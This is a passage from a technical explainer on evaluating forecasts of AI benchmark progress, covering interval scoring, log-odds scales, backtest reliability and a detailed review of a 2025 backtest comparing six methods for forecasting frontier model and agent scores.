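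With four outcomes, coverage can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the expanding-window forecasts had come with intervals of plus or minus 2.5 points, all four outcomes would fall inside, but with plus or minus 2.2 points, only one would. The perfect coverage at 2.5 points would also hide that every outcome was near the top of its interval. It helps to count misses above and below the interval separately.

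Coverage is also easy to game. A forecaster can give nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one, and score exactly 90%. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore ask for scoring rules that are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. For a single quantile, the standard proper rule is the pinball loss. If *q* is the forecast for the quantile τ, the loss is

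$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 90% chance that the next score will be 112 or less. If the score is 110, the pinball loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If it is 114, the loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Each point above the forecast adds nine times as much loss as each point below it, because outcomes above the forecast should be rare. On average, the loss is lowest when the forecaster gives the true 90% quantile. At the median, where τ is 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

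Adding the pinball losses of an interval's two ends and rescaling gives the interval score:

$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance by which } y \text{ falls outside})$$

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each point by which the outcome falls outside the interval counts the same as 20 points of extra width. Gneiting and Raftery tested three ways of making 95% intervals on 100,000 simulated forecasts each. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. Their average widths were 4.00, 5.45 and 3.79, and their interval scores, put on the same scale as the widths, were about 4.8, 7.9 and 5.2, where lower is better. The third method had the narrowest intervals on average but scored worse than the first. Its intervals shrank to a single point just when the outcome was most uncertain, a flaw that can't be detected from its coverage or average width.

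*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that 98% of models trained with a given amount of compute should stay at or below. The paper notes that average pinball loss can hide whether errors occur at low or high compute, and whether the estimates are too high or too low. It therefore also reports a signed coverage error for each range of compute, which is the share of models at or below the estimated score minus 0.98. A negative value means that more than 2% of models scored above the estimate.

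The weighted interval score averages the pinball losses over a forecast's quantiles. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) explains that this score splits into three parts, for the spread of the forecast, underprediction and overprediction. These parts show the direction of the errors as well as their size, which would be useful for AI forecasts that may be too cautious year after year.

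### All models or only the frontier

The same method can look accurate or inaccurate depending on which models it has to predict. A formula that uses only the release date predicts the same score for every model released on a given day. The six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder released together had ECI scores from 87 to 119, so a date-only forecast must miss at least one of them by at least 16 points. This problem does not arise if the target is only the best model.

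Pimpale and colleagues ran both kinds of test. When they scored predictions for all models, those based on release date had an RMSE of 0.146, or 14.6 percentage points, compared with 0.102 for those based on training compute. When they scored only frontier models, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.125 and 0.119. The choice of target probably doesn't explain the whole change, because in the second test they also fitted the curves only to frontier models. Still, the first result doesn't show that release dates are poor predictors of the frontier, because it measures error across all models.

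### Percentages near the ceiling

Suppose a model is forecast to complete 95% of tasks and completes 99%. The error is 4 percentage points, the same as if the forecast were 50% and the result 54%. But the model fails only one task in 100, when the forecast was one in 20. The odds of success were forecast at 19 to 1 and turned out to be 99 to 1.

Log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), put such differences on a common scale. With natural logarithms, going from 95% to 99% is a change of 1.65, about the same as going from 50% to 84%. Going from 50% to 54% is a change of only 0.16. Zeng and Papailiopoulos fit their method to log-odds because many benchmark scores are close to 0% or 100%. A score of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so they first lower such scores slightly.

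Raw percentages understate misses near a benchmark's ceiling, but log-odds can turn noise into large misses, so it's sensible to report both. On a benchmark with 100 questions, scores of 97% and 99% are two questions apart, a gap that two mislabelled questions could produce. In log-odds, that gap is about as large as the one between 50% and 75%.

*Forecasting* (2020) explains that medians and other quantiles convert correctly from a transformed scale back to the original one, but means don't. If a model is equally likely to score 50% or 99%, the mean of the two log-odds converts back to about 91%, while the mean score is 74.5%. A method fitted to log-odds and then judged by RMSE in percentage points can lose accuracy from this mismatch alone.

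The time horizon that METR measures has no ceiling, but it grows exponentially, which raises a similar issue. If the true value is 8 hours, forecasts of 4 and 16 hours are each off by one doubling, but the second error is twice as large in hours. RMSE in hours would therefore favour low forecasts. Bosse and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for epidemics and recommend also scoring forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where the error equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed. When they rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub this way, the ranking of the models changed, and forecasts that missed the start of an upswing were penalised more.

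### From score error to date error

Many people want to know when AI will reach a certain level, so the error they care about is in months. On a straight trend, the conversion is

$$\text{date error}\approx\frac{\text{score error}}{\text{slope of the trend}}$$

If an index rises by 4 points a quarter, a score error of 2.3 points equals about seven weeks of growth.

The error in time depends on which slope is used, though. The line fitted in June 2024 was 7.4 points too low for o1-mini, which is about six months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. But the line itself rose by only 2.3 points a year, so it would not have reached o1-mini's score until late 2027, over three years after the actual release. The six-month figure measures how far the forecast lagged behind real progress. The three-year figure is the error in the date the forecaster would have given, and it is much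 larger because the line's slope was wrong as well as its level.

For the same reason, uncertainty about dates is lopsided. If a score is 20 points below a threshold and rises 4 points a quarter, it will reach the threshold in five quarters. At 6 points a quarter it would take 3.3 quarters, and at 2 it would take ten, so equal errors in the pace give unequal errors in the date. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. That interval extends five months before the central forecast and eighteen months after it.

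On an S-shaped curve, the slope changes with the score. Suppose a model's log-odds on some benchmark rise by 2 a year. Going from 50% to 54% takes about a month, while the same four-point gain from 95% to 99% takes about ten months. A small error in percentage points near the ceiling can therefore be a large error in the date. On a scale where the trend is straight, equal score errors mean equal date errors, which is a good practical reason to use log-odds or the logarithm of the time horizon.

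Graphs can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that people tend to judge the horizontal distance between two curves, while the error used in scoring is the vertical distance. A last-value forecast of the eight-quarter series is the same curve moved one quarter to the right, so it looks like a close match even though it has been 4 points too low every quarter since quarter 4.

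Unlike a forecast score, a forecast date may have nothing to be compared with, because the models may not have reached the threshold by the end of the backtest. Dropping such cases removes many of the forecasts that expected progress too soon, which makes the method look better than it was. The tester can at least record that the models hadn't reached the threshold by the end of the backtest, and count any forecast of an earlier date as wrong.

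### One horizon at a time

Errors usually grow with the forecast horizon. For the expanding-window line on the eight-quarter series, the RMSE is 2.3 points one quarter ahead, 3.9 two quarters ahead, 5.8 three quarters ahead and 8.0 a year ahead. These figures come from four, three, two and one forecasts respectively. Pooling all ten forecasts gives an RMSE of 4.4, which is too high for the short horizons and far too low for the long ones. Adding more one-quarter forecasts would reduce the pooled figure without improving any forecast.

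Pooling can also change which forecaster wins. *Learning to forecast* (2022) describes a course whose organisers ranked participants separately for three quantities at five horizons, then summed the ranks, because scores tend to be worse at longer horizons. When they summed the raw scores instead, the second-place participant came first.

The baseline must have the same horizon as the method. The scaled error, a popular measure, divides each error by the average one-step change in the training data, so a result above 1 doesn't show that a forecast several steps ahead is worse than repeating the last value. Three quarters ahead, the expanding-window line has scaled errors of 3.0 and 2.2, but repeating the last value over the same three quarters gives an error of 12 points both times, about twice as large as the line's. Against that baseline, the line's skill is 0.77, compared with 0.68 at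 one quarter. Its skill is higher even though its RMSE is more than twice as large, because the error from repeating the last value grows faster with distance.

Models aren't released at regular intervals, so the tester must group forecasts by how far ahead they look, such as under three months, three to six months, and six to twelve. Each band needs its own RMSE, mean signed error and coverage, along with the number of models and frontier records in it. Comparing a backtest with a published year-ahead forecast requires the band around twelve months.

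## What statistical theory says a backtest can tell you

The average error of a backtest describes a procedure, such as "fit a straight line to all the releases so far and extend it", rather than the line fitted today, whose forecasts have no outcomes to be checked against yet. The average is close to the expected error of the next real forecast only if the relationship between scores and dates is stable, there are enough forecast origins, and the errors don't depend too heavily on one another.

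A stable trend matters most, because more data can't make up for the lack of one. If the trend changes after the last forecast origin, a longer backtest gives a more precise estimate of an error that no longer applies.

### How much a few forecasts are worth

Suppose that the trend is stable and that the errors are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. The RMSE still varies by chance from one backtest to another. If a backtest gives an RMSE of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true figure depends on the number of forecasts:

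| Forecasts | True RMSE, in points |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0 to 28.7 |
| 12 | 7.2 to 16.5 |
| 100 | 8.8 to 11.6 |

Dependence between forecast errors makes these intervals wider. When the true trend is a straight line and the noise is independent, errors in successive test blocks are uncorrelated, even though each training set contains all the earlier ones. This is because two effects cancel exactly. If the first score is too low by chance, every later fitted line is too steep, which pushes all the errors in the same direction. But if the score for quarter 5 is too high by chance, the forecast for quarter 5 is too low, and the refitted line then makes the forecast for quarter 6 too high, which pushes the two errors in opposite directions.

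West and McCracken prove that, in large samples, the usual standard error of the mean forecast error needs no correction under an expanding window for many linear models. Under a fixed scheme, the squared standard error has to be multiplied by 1 + *P*/*R*, where *P* is the number of forecasts and *R* is the size of the training set.

The cancellation fails when surprises last, as when a new training technique raises the scores of later models as well as the first one to use it. Suppose each quarter's index equals the previous quarter's plus an average gain and a permanent random surprise. If we fit straight lines to an expanding window that starts with four quarters, the forecast errors in quarters 5 and 6 have a correlation of 0.43. The average of the four errors in quarters 5 to 8 is about as uncertain as the average of two independent errors.

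A change in trend has the same effect, but stronger. The four errors in the eight-quarter example all come from the same slow start, so they amount to one finding, that the trend sped up after quarter 4.

Overlapping test periods also reduce the amount of evidence a backtest provides. Year-ahead forecasts made one quarter apart share nine of their twelve months. If quarterly surprises are independent and permanent, and the average gain is known, this overlap gives the forecasts' errors a correlation of 0.75. Six forecasts from successive quarters then provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

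Within a test block, all the forecasts come from the same fitted line, and many of the models come from the same few laboratories. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the mean of *n* errors is as uncertain as the mean of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. For ten models and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 1.8. The mean squared error suffers less, because the squares of normal errors have a correlation of only ρ², but ten models still count as about three. So it would be a mistake to read three blocks of ten models as 30 trials, and they may not even amount to three independent tests of how the method copes with a new period.

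### Whether to hold data back at all

Some econometricians doubt that a backtest is a good way to choose between models. The best-known critic is Francis Diebold, who with Roberto Mariano devised the standard test for comparing two sets of forecasts. The Diebold–Mariano test takes the difference between the two losses (for instance, squared errors) at each date, averages the differences, and divides by the standard error of that average. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of two inflation forecasts with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. One of them was bound to have the lower error, so the test checks whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

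The test requires the difference between two forecasters' losses to have a constant mean and variance, though the losses themselves need not. A period that is hard to forecast usually raises both losses, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared increase. A ranking of methods can therefore stay the same after a change that makes all their errors larger.

Diebold objects that researchers went on to use such tests to compare *models*, by splitting the data and simulating past forecasts. He argues that if the models are known, it is better to compare them on all the data. For two linear models with normal errors, where one contains the other and the larger is true, the most powerful test is the ordinary F-test on the full sample. Bayesian comparison also uses every observation.

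Full-sample comparison needs some guard against overfitting, which it gets by penalising extra coefficients. For a linear regression with *k* coefficients and *T* observations, two standard criteria multiply the in-sample mean squared error by a factor:

$$\text{AIC: } e^{2k/T}\qquad\qquad \text{SIC: } T^{k/T}$$

With 12 frontier records, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) favors adding a third coefficient to a straight line only if doing so cuts the in-sample mean squared error by more than 15%. The Schwarz information criterion (SIC) requires a cut of more than 19%. An expanding-window backtest can select the true model in the long run if that model is among the candidates, but SIC does too, with less work and without setting data aside.

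The cost of setting data aside can be worked out. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, studied expanding-window comparisons between a regression and a larger one with *q* extra predictors. The Wald statistic *W* is a conventional measure of the evidence that the extra predictors matter. In the simplest case, the larger model's advantage in total squared forecast error, divided by the noise variance, is approximately

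$$W_{\text{all data}}-W_{\text{first training set}}+q\log\rho$$

where ρ is now the share of the data in the first training set. The backtest therefore subtracts whatever evidence the first training set contained. If the extra predictors really do help, *W* grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations, so a first training set with half the releases removes about half the evidence. Diebold took the result as confirmation that simulated forecasts lose power and bring no extra benefit in return.

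Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, argues that out-of-sample tests help with overfitting and instability, but accepts that they may be less powerful for testing a specific feature of a model. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, measured the protection against overfitting. They simulated 50 observations of pure noise, so the true model had no predictors, and counted how often a regression with useless predictors beat the true model by a margin that looked significant.

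In-sample, a single regression with four useless predictors appeared statistically significant 5% of the time. When the researcher could choose the best four from a pool of 25, the rate was above 70%. Out of sample, the rate reached 5% only when the pool had 20 predictors, which meant searching through 4,845 regressions. The out-of-sample rate is lower because estimation error makes a fitted model look better on its own data and worse on new data. For a model with *k* coefficients, the average gap between the two is 2*k* times the noise variance, so out-of-sample testing protects best against false positives when models have many coefficients. This protection also depends on using standard critical values, and it is weaker under some tests that compensate larger models for their estimation error.

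Rossi illustrates instability with inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters. Both were too low in the 1970s and too high for long afterwards. A conventional test over the whole period found no bias, with p-values of about 0.8, because the early and late errors cancelled out. Rossi's test of successive shorter periods rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased and efficient.

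The eight-quarter series shows what each side gets right. A straight line fitted to all eight values has an in-sample RMSE of 1.14, which the AIC penalty raises to 1.47. If the index keeps rising by 4 points and reaches 126 in quarter 9, the line forecasts 123.9, an error of 2.1. The backtest's RMSE of 2.28 is much closer to that error, because the penalty allows for estimation noise but not for a change in trend. But if a full-sample comparison included a line with a bend at quarter 4, that line would rank first, since it fits every value exactly, and it would forecast 126.

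Diebold's argument for full-sample criteria is stronger when the goal is to rank methods on a few dozen releases. A first training set of ten AI models out of 38 uses up about a quarter of the data, and protection against overfitting matters less when most of the candidate methods are trend lines with two or three coefficients. The case for backtesting is stronger when estimating how large the errors will be. AI progress has already changed pace, and a full-sample criterion can account for that only if the candidates include a suitable forecasting model.

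The two uses are compatible. Diebold thinks backtests can help show when and why a method did well, provided the tester uses the data as they stood at the time of each forecast. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting in-sample and out-of-sample results together, partly because a good backtest result is more likely to be a fluke if the model fits its training data badly.

### Reporting the best window

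A backtest also gives the tester new choices to search through, such as the window size. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) lists well-known studies of monthly exchange rates that used windows of 93, 120 and 216 observations, usually without checking whether another size would have changed the conclusion.

If a researcher tries many window sizes and reports the one with the most impressive result, the usual significance test finds forecasting ability too often. If the researcher instead picks one size arbitrarily, the backtest may miss forecasting ability that a different size would have shown. With an expanding window, the relevant size is that of the first training set.

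Their remedy is to run all the sizes and allow for the search:

1. Set a range of window sizes in advance. They suggest 15% to 85% of the sample.
2. Run the backtest at every size in the range. For each one, compute the usual test statistic, which is the average difference in loss between two methods divided by its standard error.
3. Take either the largest of these statistics, ignoring their signs, or their average.
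4. Compare the result with a critical value worked out for that maximum or average, instead of the one for a single window.

The last step is needed because the largest of many statistics is often large by chance. If ten window sizes gave independent results, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed a 5% significance test even if the two methods were equally good. The real chance is lower because different windows share much of their data, but Hansen and Timmermann report that searching over the split can more than quadruple the 5% false-positive rate.

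Allowing for the search over window sizes doesn't always weaken a result. When Rossi and Inoue re-examined exchange rate models this way, they found much stronger evidence of forecasting ability than earlier studies had, in several cases because short windows did well.

Their critical values are of little use for frontier models because they assume large samples. With a dozen records, 15% is fewer than two, too few to fit a line. A tester can still publish the error for every feasible size of first training set. If a method beats drift (adding the average past gain to the latest score) with a first training set of five records but loses with four or six, the reader can see that the win depends on that choice and is weak evidence for the method.

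### Choosing the best of several methods

The same problem arises when a tester compares several methods on the same blocks and reports the winner's error. Suppose six methods are equally accurate, and a backtest measures each with four independent, normally distributed errors. If the errors are also independent between methods, the lowest of the six mean squared errors will average about 31% of the true value, which corresponds to an RMSE about 44% too low.

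Methods are tested on the same AI models, so their errors rise and fall together, which reduces the bias from picking the best scorer. Suppose each method's measured RMSE has a standard error of 3 percentage points and is roughly normally distributed. On average, the best-scoring of six equally good methods then looks 3.8 points better than it is if their results are independent, and 1.2 points better if the correlation between them is 0.9. A winning margin of 1 point is weak evidence that the winner is more accurate if chance alone typically makes the winner look that much better.

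Small backtests also often fail to identify the better of two methods. If the methods' errors are independent and one method's true RMSE is 20% lower than the other's, the better method scores a lower RMSE in 66% of backtests with four forecasts, 77% with 12, and about 99% with 100.

Counting wins by block does not make up for the shortage of data. If the three blocks are independent, one of two equally good methods will beat the other in all three 25% of the time, and one of six equally good methods will come first in at least two 44% of the time.

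Rossi and Inoue's reasoning applies directly here, so the tester should compare the winner's lead over a baseline with the lead that the best of six methods would get by luck, not the lead that one method chosen in advance would get. Hansen and Timmermann cite several tests of this kind, including one by Halbert White. Diebold notes that accounting for such a search in a finite sample requires simulation, which usually means resampling the observed results many times. With only three blocks, there is very little to resample. Even the simplest such test, which randomly swaps the labels of two methods in each block, has only eight arrangements, so its smallest one-sided p-value is 12.5%. The test needs at least five blocks to reach the 5% level.

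A cleaner solution is to choose the method on the earlier blocks and measure its error on the last one. This removes the selection bias, but the error estimate is noisy because it comes from a single block. Publishing the errors of all six methods takes no extra work and lets readers see how much better the chosen method did than the others.

### Testing for a forecast breakdown

The questions so far have been about which method is best and how accurate it is. A tester might also ask whether one method has stopped working as well as its own past fit suggested it would. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a breakdown as out-of-sample performance that is significantly worse than in-sample performance. At each origin, their test computes the "surprise loss":

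$$\text{surprise loss}=\text{loss on the new forecast}-\text{average loss in the training set}$$

For the expanding-window line on the eight-quarter series, with squared error as the loss, the results are:

| Quarter | Average loss in training set | Loss on forecast | Surprise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 5.76 | 5.44 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 5.76 | 5.04 |
| 8 | 1.06 | 5.22 | 4.16 |

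The test statistic is the average surprise loss (4.66 here) times the square root of the number of forecasts, divided by an estimate of the standard deviation that allows for correlated losses. In a large sample, a value above 1.645 indicates a breakdown at the 5% level.

The training losses in the table rise from 0 to 1.06 because each refit includes more of the new trend. Perron and Yamamoto (2018) object to expanding windows for this reason in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*. Once data from after the break enter the training set, the in-sample and out-of-sample losses become more alike, and the break is harder to detect. They recommend a fixed window for this test, even though it usually forecasts worse. On the eight-quarter series, a line that stays fixed after quarter 4 has an average surprise loss of 30, compared with 4.66 when the line is refit.

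They also point out that the test assumes the tester knows when the break happened and splits the data there. If the split is in the wrong place, the test can even be less likely to detect a larger break than a smaller one. One of their alternatives tries many splits, looks in each for the date at which the average loss changed most, and takes the largest result. Like Rossi and Inoue's remedy, it needs its own critical values.

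Overfitting causes some surprise loss even when nothing has changed, so Giacomini and Rossi propose subtracting an estimate of it. For an expanding window, their simplest correction to the average surprise loss is

$$\frac{2k\sigma^2}{n}\log\Big(1+\frac nm\Big)$$

where *m* is the size of the first training set, *n* is the number of forecasts, *k* is the number of coefficients and σ² is the noise variance. With four quarters in the first training set, four forecasts and a straight line, that is 0.69σ². The expected surprise loss on a stable straight trend is actually 1.4σ², about twice as much. The formula assumes a predictor that keeps varying over the same range, whereas a release date always lies beyond the dates in the training set, where errors in the slope do more damage.

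In Giacomini and Rossi's simulations, the test worked well with at least 100 observations on each side of the split, but gave too many false alarms with 50 in the training set. The overfitting correction removed most of the excess false alarms, except under the fixed scheme, which Perron and Yamamoto prefer for detecting breaks. A dozen frontier records are too few for the formal test, but the table of surprise losses is still worth making.

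A breakdown doesn't always mean the method needs replacing. The slope of the trend may have changed, or the scores may have become noisier around the same trend. In the second case, the line still gives the best point forecast under squared error, and only the interval around it needs to be wider.

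## The 2025 backtest of six forecasting methods on 38 models

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn used an expanding-window backtest to choose a method for forecasting AI agents. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it run commands and work on a task over many steps. In their summary, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), they explain that they wanted to predict the performance of the best agent at any given time, while earlier studies often predicted the average performance of future models.

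The 2025 backtest compared six methods on past data, and one was then chosen to produce the published forecasts for January 2026. Those forecasts extended much further ahead than the ones in the backtest, and they covered different benchmarks and a newer generation of models. The backtest is therefore better evidence of how the six methods compare over a few months than of how wrong the published forecasts were likely to be.

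### The data

The scores come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face compared open models, whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face tested every model on the same six benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR test reasoning, and MATH Level 5 contains difficult mathematics problems. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro contains exam questions from many subjects.

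By February 2025, Hugging Face had scored 3,751 models. Pimpale and colleagues used 38 that also had Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. They divided these into four blocks by release date, which gave them three splits, with training sets of 10, 20 and 29 models and test blocks of 10, 9 and 9.

The leaderboard covered only open models, so the "frontier" in this backtest is the best open model on it. The backtest leaves out closed models such as GPT-4, which led the field for most of the period.

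### One step or two

Each method starts from one of two inputs, the release date or the logarithm of training compute. A one-step method puts the input *x* straight into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which gives the forecast score *ŝ* on a benchmark:

$$\hat s=\sigma(a+bx)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A two-step method first uses a straight line to predict a capability metric *m*, which is either Elo or PC-1. A sigmoid then converts the metric into a benchmark score:

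$$\hat m=c+dx\qquad\qquad \hat s=\sigma(\alpha+\beta\hat m)$$

The six methods combine each of two inputs with three paths to the benchmark (direct, through Elo and through PC-1).

Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to frontier models, because it has to describe how the best models improve. They fitted the sigmoid relating the metric to the benchmark using all the models in the training set. A one-step method uses a single curve to forecast the frontier, so they fitted that curve only to frontier models.

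Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier's Elo is 1,150 at the forecast origin and rises by 8 points a month. The line gives 1,174 for a model released three months later. If the sigmoid passes 50% at an Elo of 1,200 and β is 0.01, the forecast score is 44%. If the model's Elo turns out to be 1,224, the sigmoid gives 56%, so a miss of 50 Elo points produces a miss of 12 percentage points in the score. Near the top of the curve, where the forecast Elo might be 1,500, the same miss would change the score by less than 2 percentage points.

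It may look as if the second step allows a more complicated forecast, but it doesn't. Putting the line into the sigmoid gives

$$\hat s=\sigma\big((\alpha+\beta c)+\beta d\,x\big)$$

This is again a sigmoid in *x* with two coefficients. The one-step and two-step methods can produce the same curves, so one can forecast better than the other only if its coefficients are estimated better, which depends on the data used to fit them. In the first split on MMLU-Pro, the one-step curve for release date is fitted to five frontier records. The two-step method through Elo fits its line to only four records, but it fits its sigmoid to ten models, and to 20 and 29 in later splits.

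The two-step method assumes that models with the same Elo or PC-1 get the same benchmark score, regardless of when they came out or whether they are frontier models. If newer models do better on a benchmark than older models with the same Elo, the forecasts will be too low.

### Predicting every model

Pimpale and colleagues first tested single predictors on all the models in the test blocks, using the actual value of each predictor. On their scale, a perfect benchmark score is 1, so an RMSE of 0.068 is 6.8 percentage points.

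| Predictor of the benchmark score | RMSE, all models |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo | 0.080 |
| Log training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

The comparison is uneven because the predictors contain very different amounts of information about the new model. Calculating its PC-1 requires its scores on the other five benchmarks, and calculating its Elo rating requires votes from people who have used it. Elo ratings also keep changing, so the test is fair only if each split used the ratings from its own date. A release date gives no information about the individual model except when it came out.

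The most important thing a date-only formula omits is model size, so it gives large and small models released together the same score. PC-1 does reflect size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed a large sample of results from the same leaderboard and found that the dominant factor in the scores was largely a proxy for model size. This is a problem for using PC-1 to measure general ability, but it helps a lot in predicting scores for a mix of large and small models.

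Training compute also reflects size, but developers differ in how much capability they get from it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) covers 77 open models from 21 families. Within each family, PC-1 rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9, but the line differed between families, so a single curve for all of them mixes different relationships. When the paper predicted stronger models from weaker ones, compute gave much larger errors than the principal components did, which is consistent with the order in the table.

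Some of the error in the table comes from the leaderboard's scoring, which marked a MATH answer as correct only if the model finished with a set phrase. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a discussion on the leaderboard's site, ChuckMcSneed asked why that model did so badly at mathematics, and the leaderboard's team replied that the model ignored the required format. Its MATH score in the data of Pimpale and colleagues is 0.01.

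In the same month that the study came out, Hugging Face replaced the grading program and regraded every model (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). MATH scores rose by 4.66 points on average. They more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models.

Even one wrong score can matter in a backtest this small. If a method had sensibly forecast 30% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on MATH, the miss of 29 points, averaged over the 168 forecasts for 28 models on six benchmarks, would add 0.0005 to its mean squared error. That is about a tenth of PC-1's mean squared error. The wrong scores were also used to calculate the PC-1 values that predicted the other five benchmarks, so it's hard to know which methods would have improved most with correct scores.

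### Predicting the frontier

The second test is closer to a real forecast. Pimpale and colleagues ran each complete path from date or compute to benchmark score and evaluated it only on frontier models. The last column of the table compares each two-step path with the one-step path from the same input.

| Path to the benchmark score | RMSE, frontier models | Mean squared error compared with the one-step path |
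|---|---|---|
| Date to PC-1 | 0.082 | 57% lower |
| Date to Elo | 0.095 | 42% lower |
| Compute to PC-1 | 0.105 | 22% lower |
| Compute alone | 0.119 | |
| Date alone | 0.125 | |
| Compute to Elo | 0.197 | 174% higher |

Release date came last when the test included every model, but the two best methods here start from it. One reason is that small models rarely set records, so forecasting only records removes most of the differences in size that the date can't capture. This leaves the improvement of the best models over time. The date also reflects better algorithms and training data, which a count of arithmetic operations misses.

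But the date does well only when it is used to predict a capability metric first. Used alone, it ranks second from last, at 0.125. Since the one-step and two-step paths can produce the same curves, the improvement to 0.082 must come from fitting the sigmoid to many models instead of a few record-setting ones. The backtest therefore supports using the frontier to estimate how fast the best models improve, and all the models to estimate what benchmark score a given level of capability corresponds to.

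Compute to Elo doesn't fit this pattern, since the extra step made it much worse than compute alone. Developers can make a chatbot's answers more popular without using much more training compute, so a line from compute to Elo fitted to a handful of records can have badly wrong coefficients. This is a likely reason for the poor result, and one bad split would be enough to produce it. If two splits had an RMSE of 0.095 and the third had 0.314, the combined RMSE would be 0.197.

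The smaller gaps in the table deserve little weight. When the models are in date order, MMLU-Pro has four new records in the test blocks and MuSR has none. If each of the other four benchmarks had as many as MMLU-Pro, a path from release date would be tested on about 20 outcomes. With 20 independent, normally distributed errors, the 95% confidence interval for date to Elo would run from 0.073 to 0.137, which includes every other figure in the table except that for compute to Elo. The comparison is more reliable than this interval suggests because the paths are tested on many of the same models, but one model can set records on several benchmarks, which reduces the number of independent outcomes. Some of the winner's lead is probably also luck, because the backtest compares six methods on three blocks.

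None of the six methods is a simple baseline, such as repeating the current record, which may be hard to beat over such short periods. The best MMLU-Pro score among the first ten models was Yi-34B-Chat's 0.41, and Qwen1.5-32B scored 0.45 about three months later. Repeating 0.41 would have been 4 points too low, an error half the RMSE of the best path in the table. On MuSR, repeating the record from January 2024 would have been exactly right until September. These are only two cases, and the rule would surely do badly a year ahead. Still, an RMSE of 8 or 9 points over two or three months isn't obviously a good result.

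### Choosing date to Elo

The date-to-PC-1 path performed best in the frontier test, but Pimpale and colleagues used the date-to-Elo path for their main forecasts. Apollo Research attributes the choice to both the backtest results and the availability of data. PC-1 requires comparable scores for every model on a common set of benchmarks, and these scores are often missing for closed models. Chatbot Arena publishes ratings for most leading models, open or closed.

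Compute would have been a worse choice for the same practical reason, and the problem has grown since. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record for 62 selected models up to August 2026. All 35 open models had an estimate of training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed models did not, including every closed model from 2026. A method that requires training compute can't forecast the frontier if the leading developers keep that figure secret, even if the method performs well on open models.

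Accepting an RMSE 1.3 points higher for a method that works on the models of interest seems reasonable, particularly when the backtest can't reliably distinguish 0.082 from 0.095. But the backtest measured how well date predicts Elo for open models, while the forecasts are about the best agents of any kind, most of them built on closed models. The backtest is therefore only indirect evidence for the accuracy of those forecasts.

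For the forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues kept the structure and fitted a new sigmoid from Elo to the score on each of three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench contains tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench contains open-ended problems in machine-learning research. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a human expert, and scores can go higher.

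They made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation. The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench used 17 models they had tested with their own simple set-up. The high-elicitation forecasts used the best publicly reported scores, which didn't exist for RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Later threshold | Forecast date and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
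| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90%, high elicitation | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90%, high elicitation | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.0, low elicitation | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports best scores of 80.9%, 82% and 1.13 at the end of 2025, so the method's forecasts were somewhat too high on one benchmark and too low on the other two.

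Pimpale and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. They drew 10,000 random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and refitted the method to each. The spread of the resulting forecasts shows how much they depend on which models were in the dataset. It doesn't account for a change in the trend, since every sample comes from the same historical data. The backtest can't check the intervals because its results are RMSEs, which don't measure how often the actual values fell inside them.

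### From question-answering to agents

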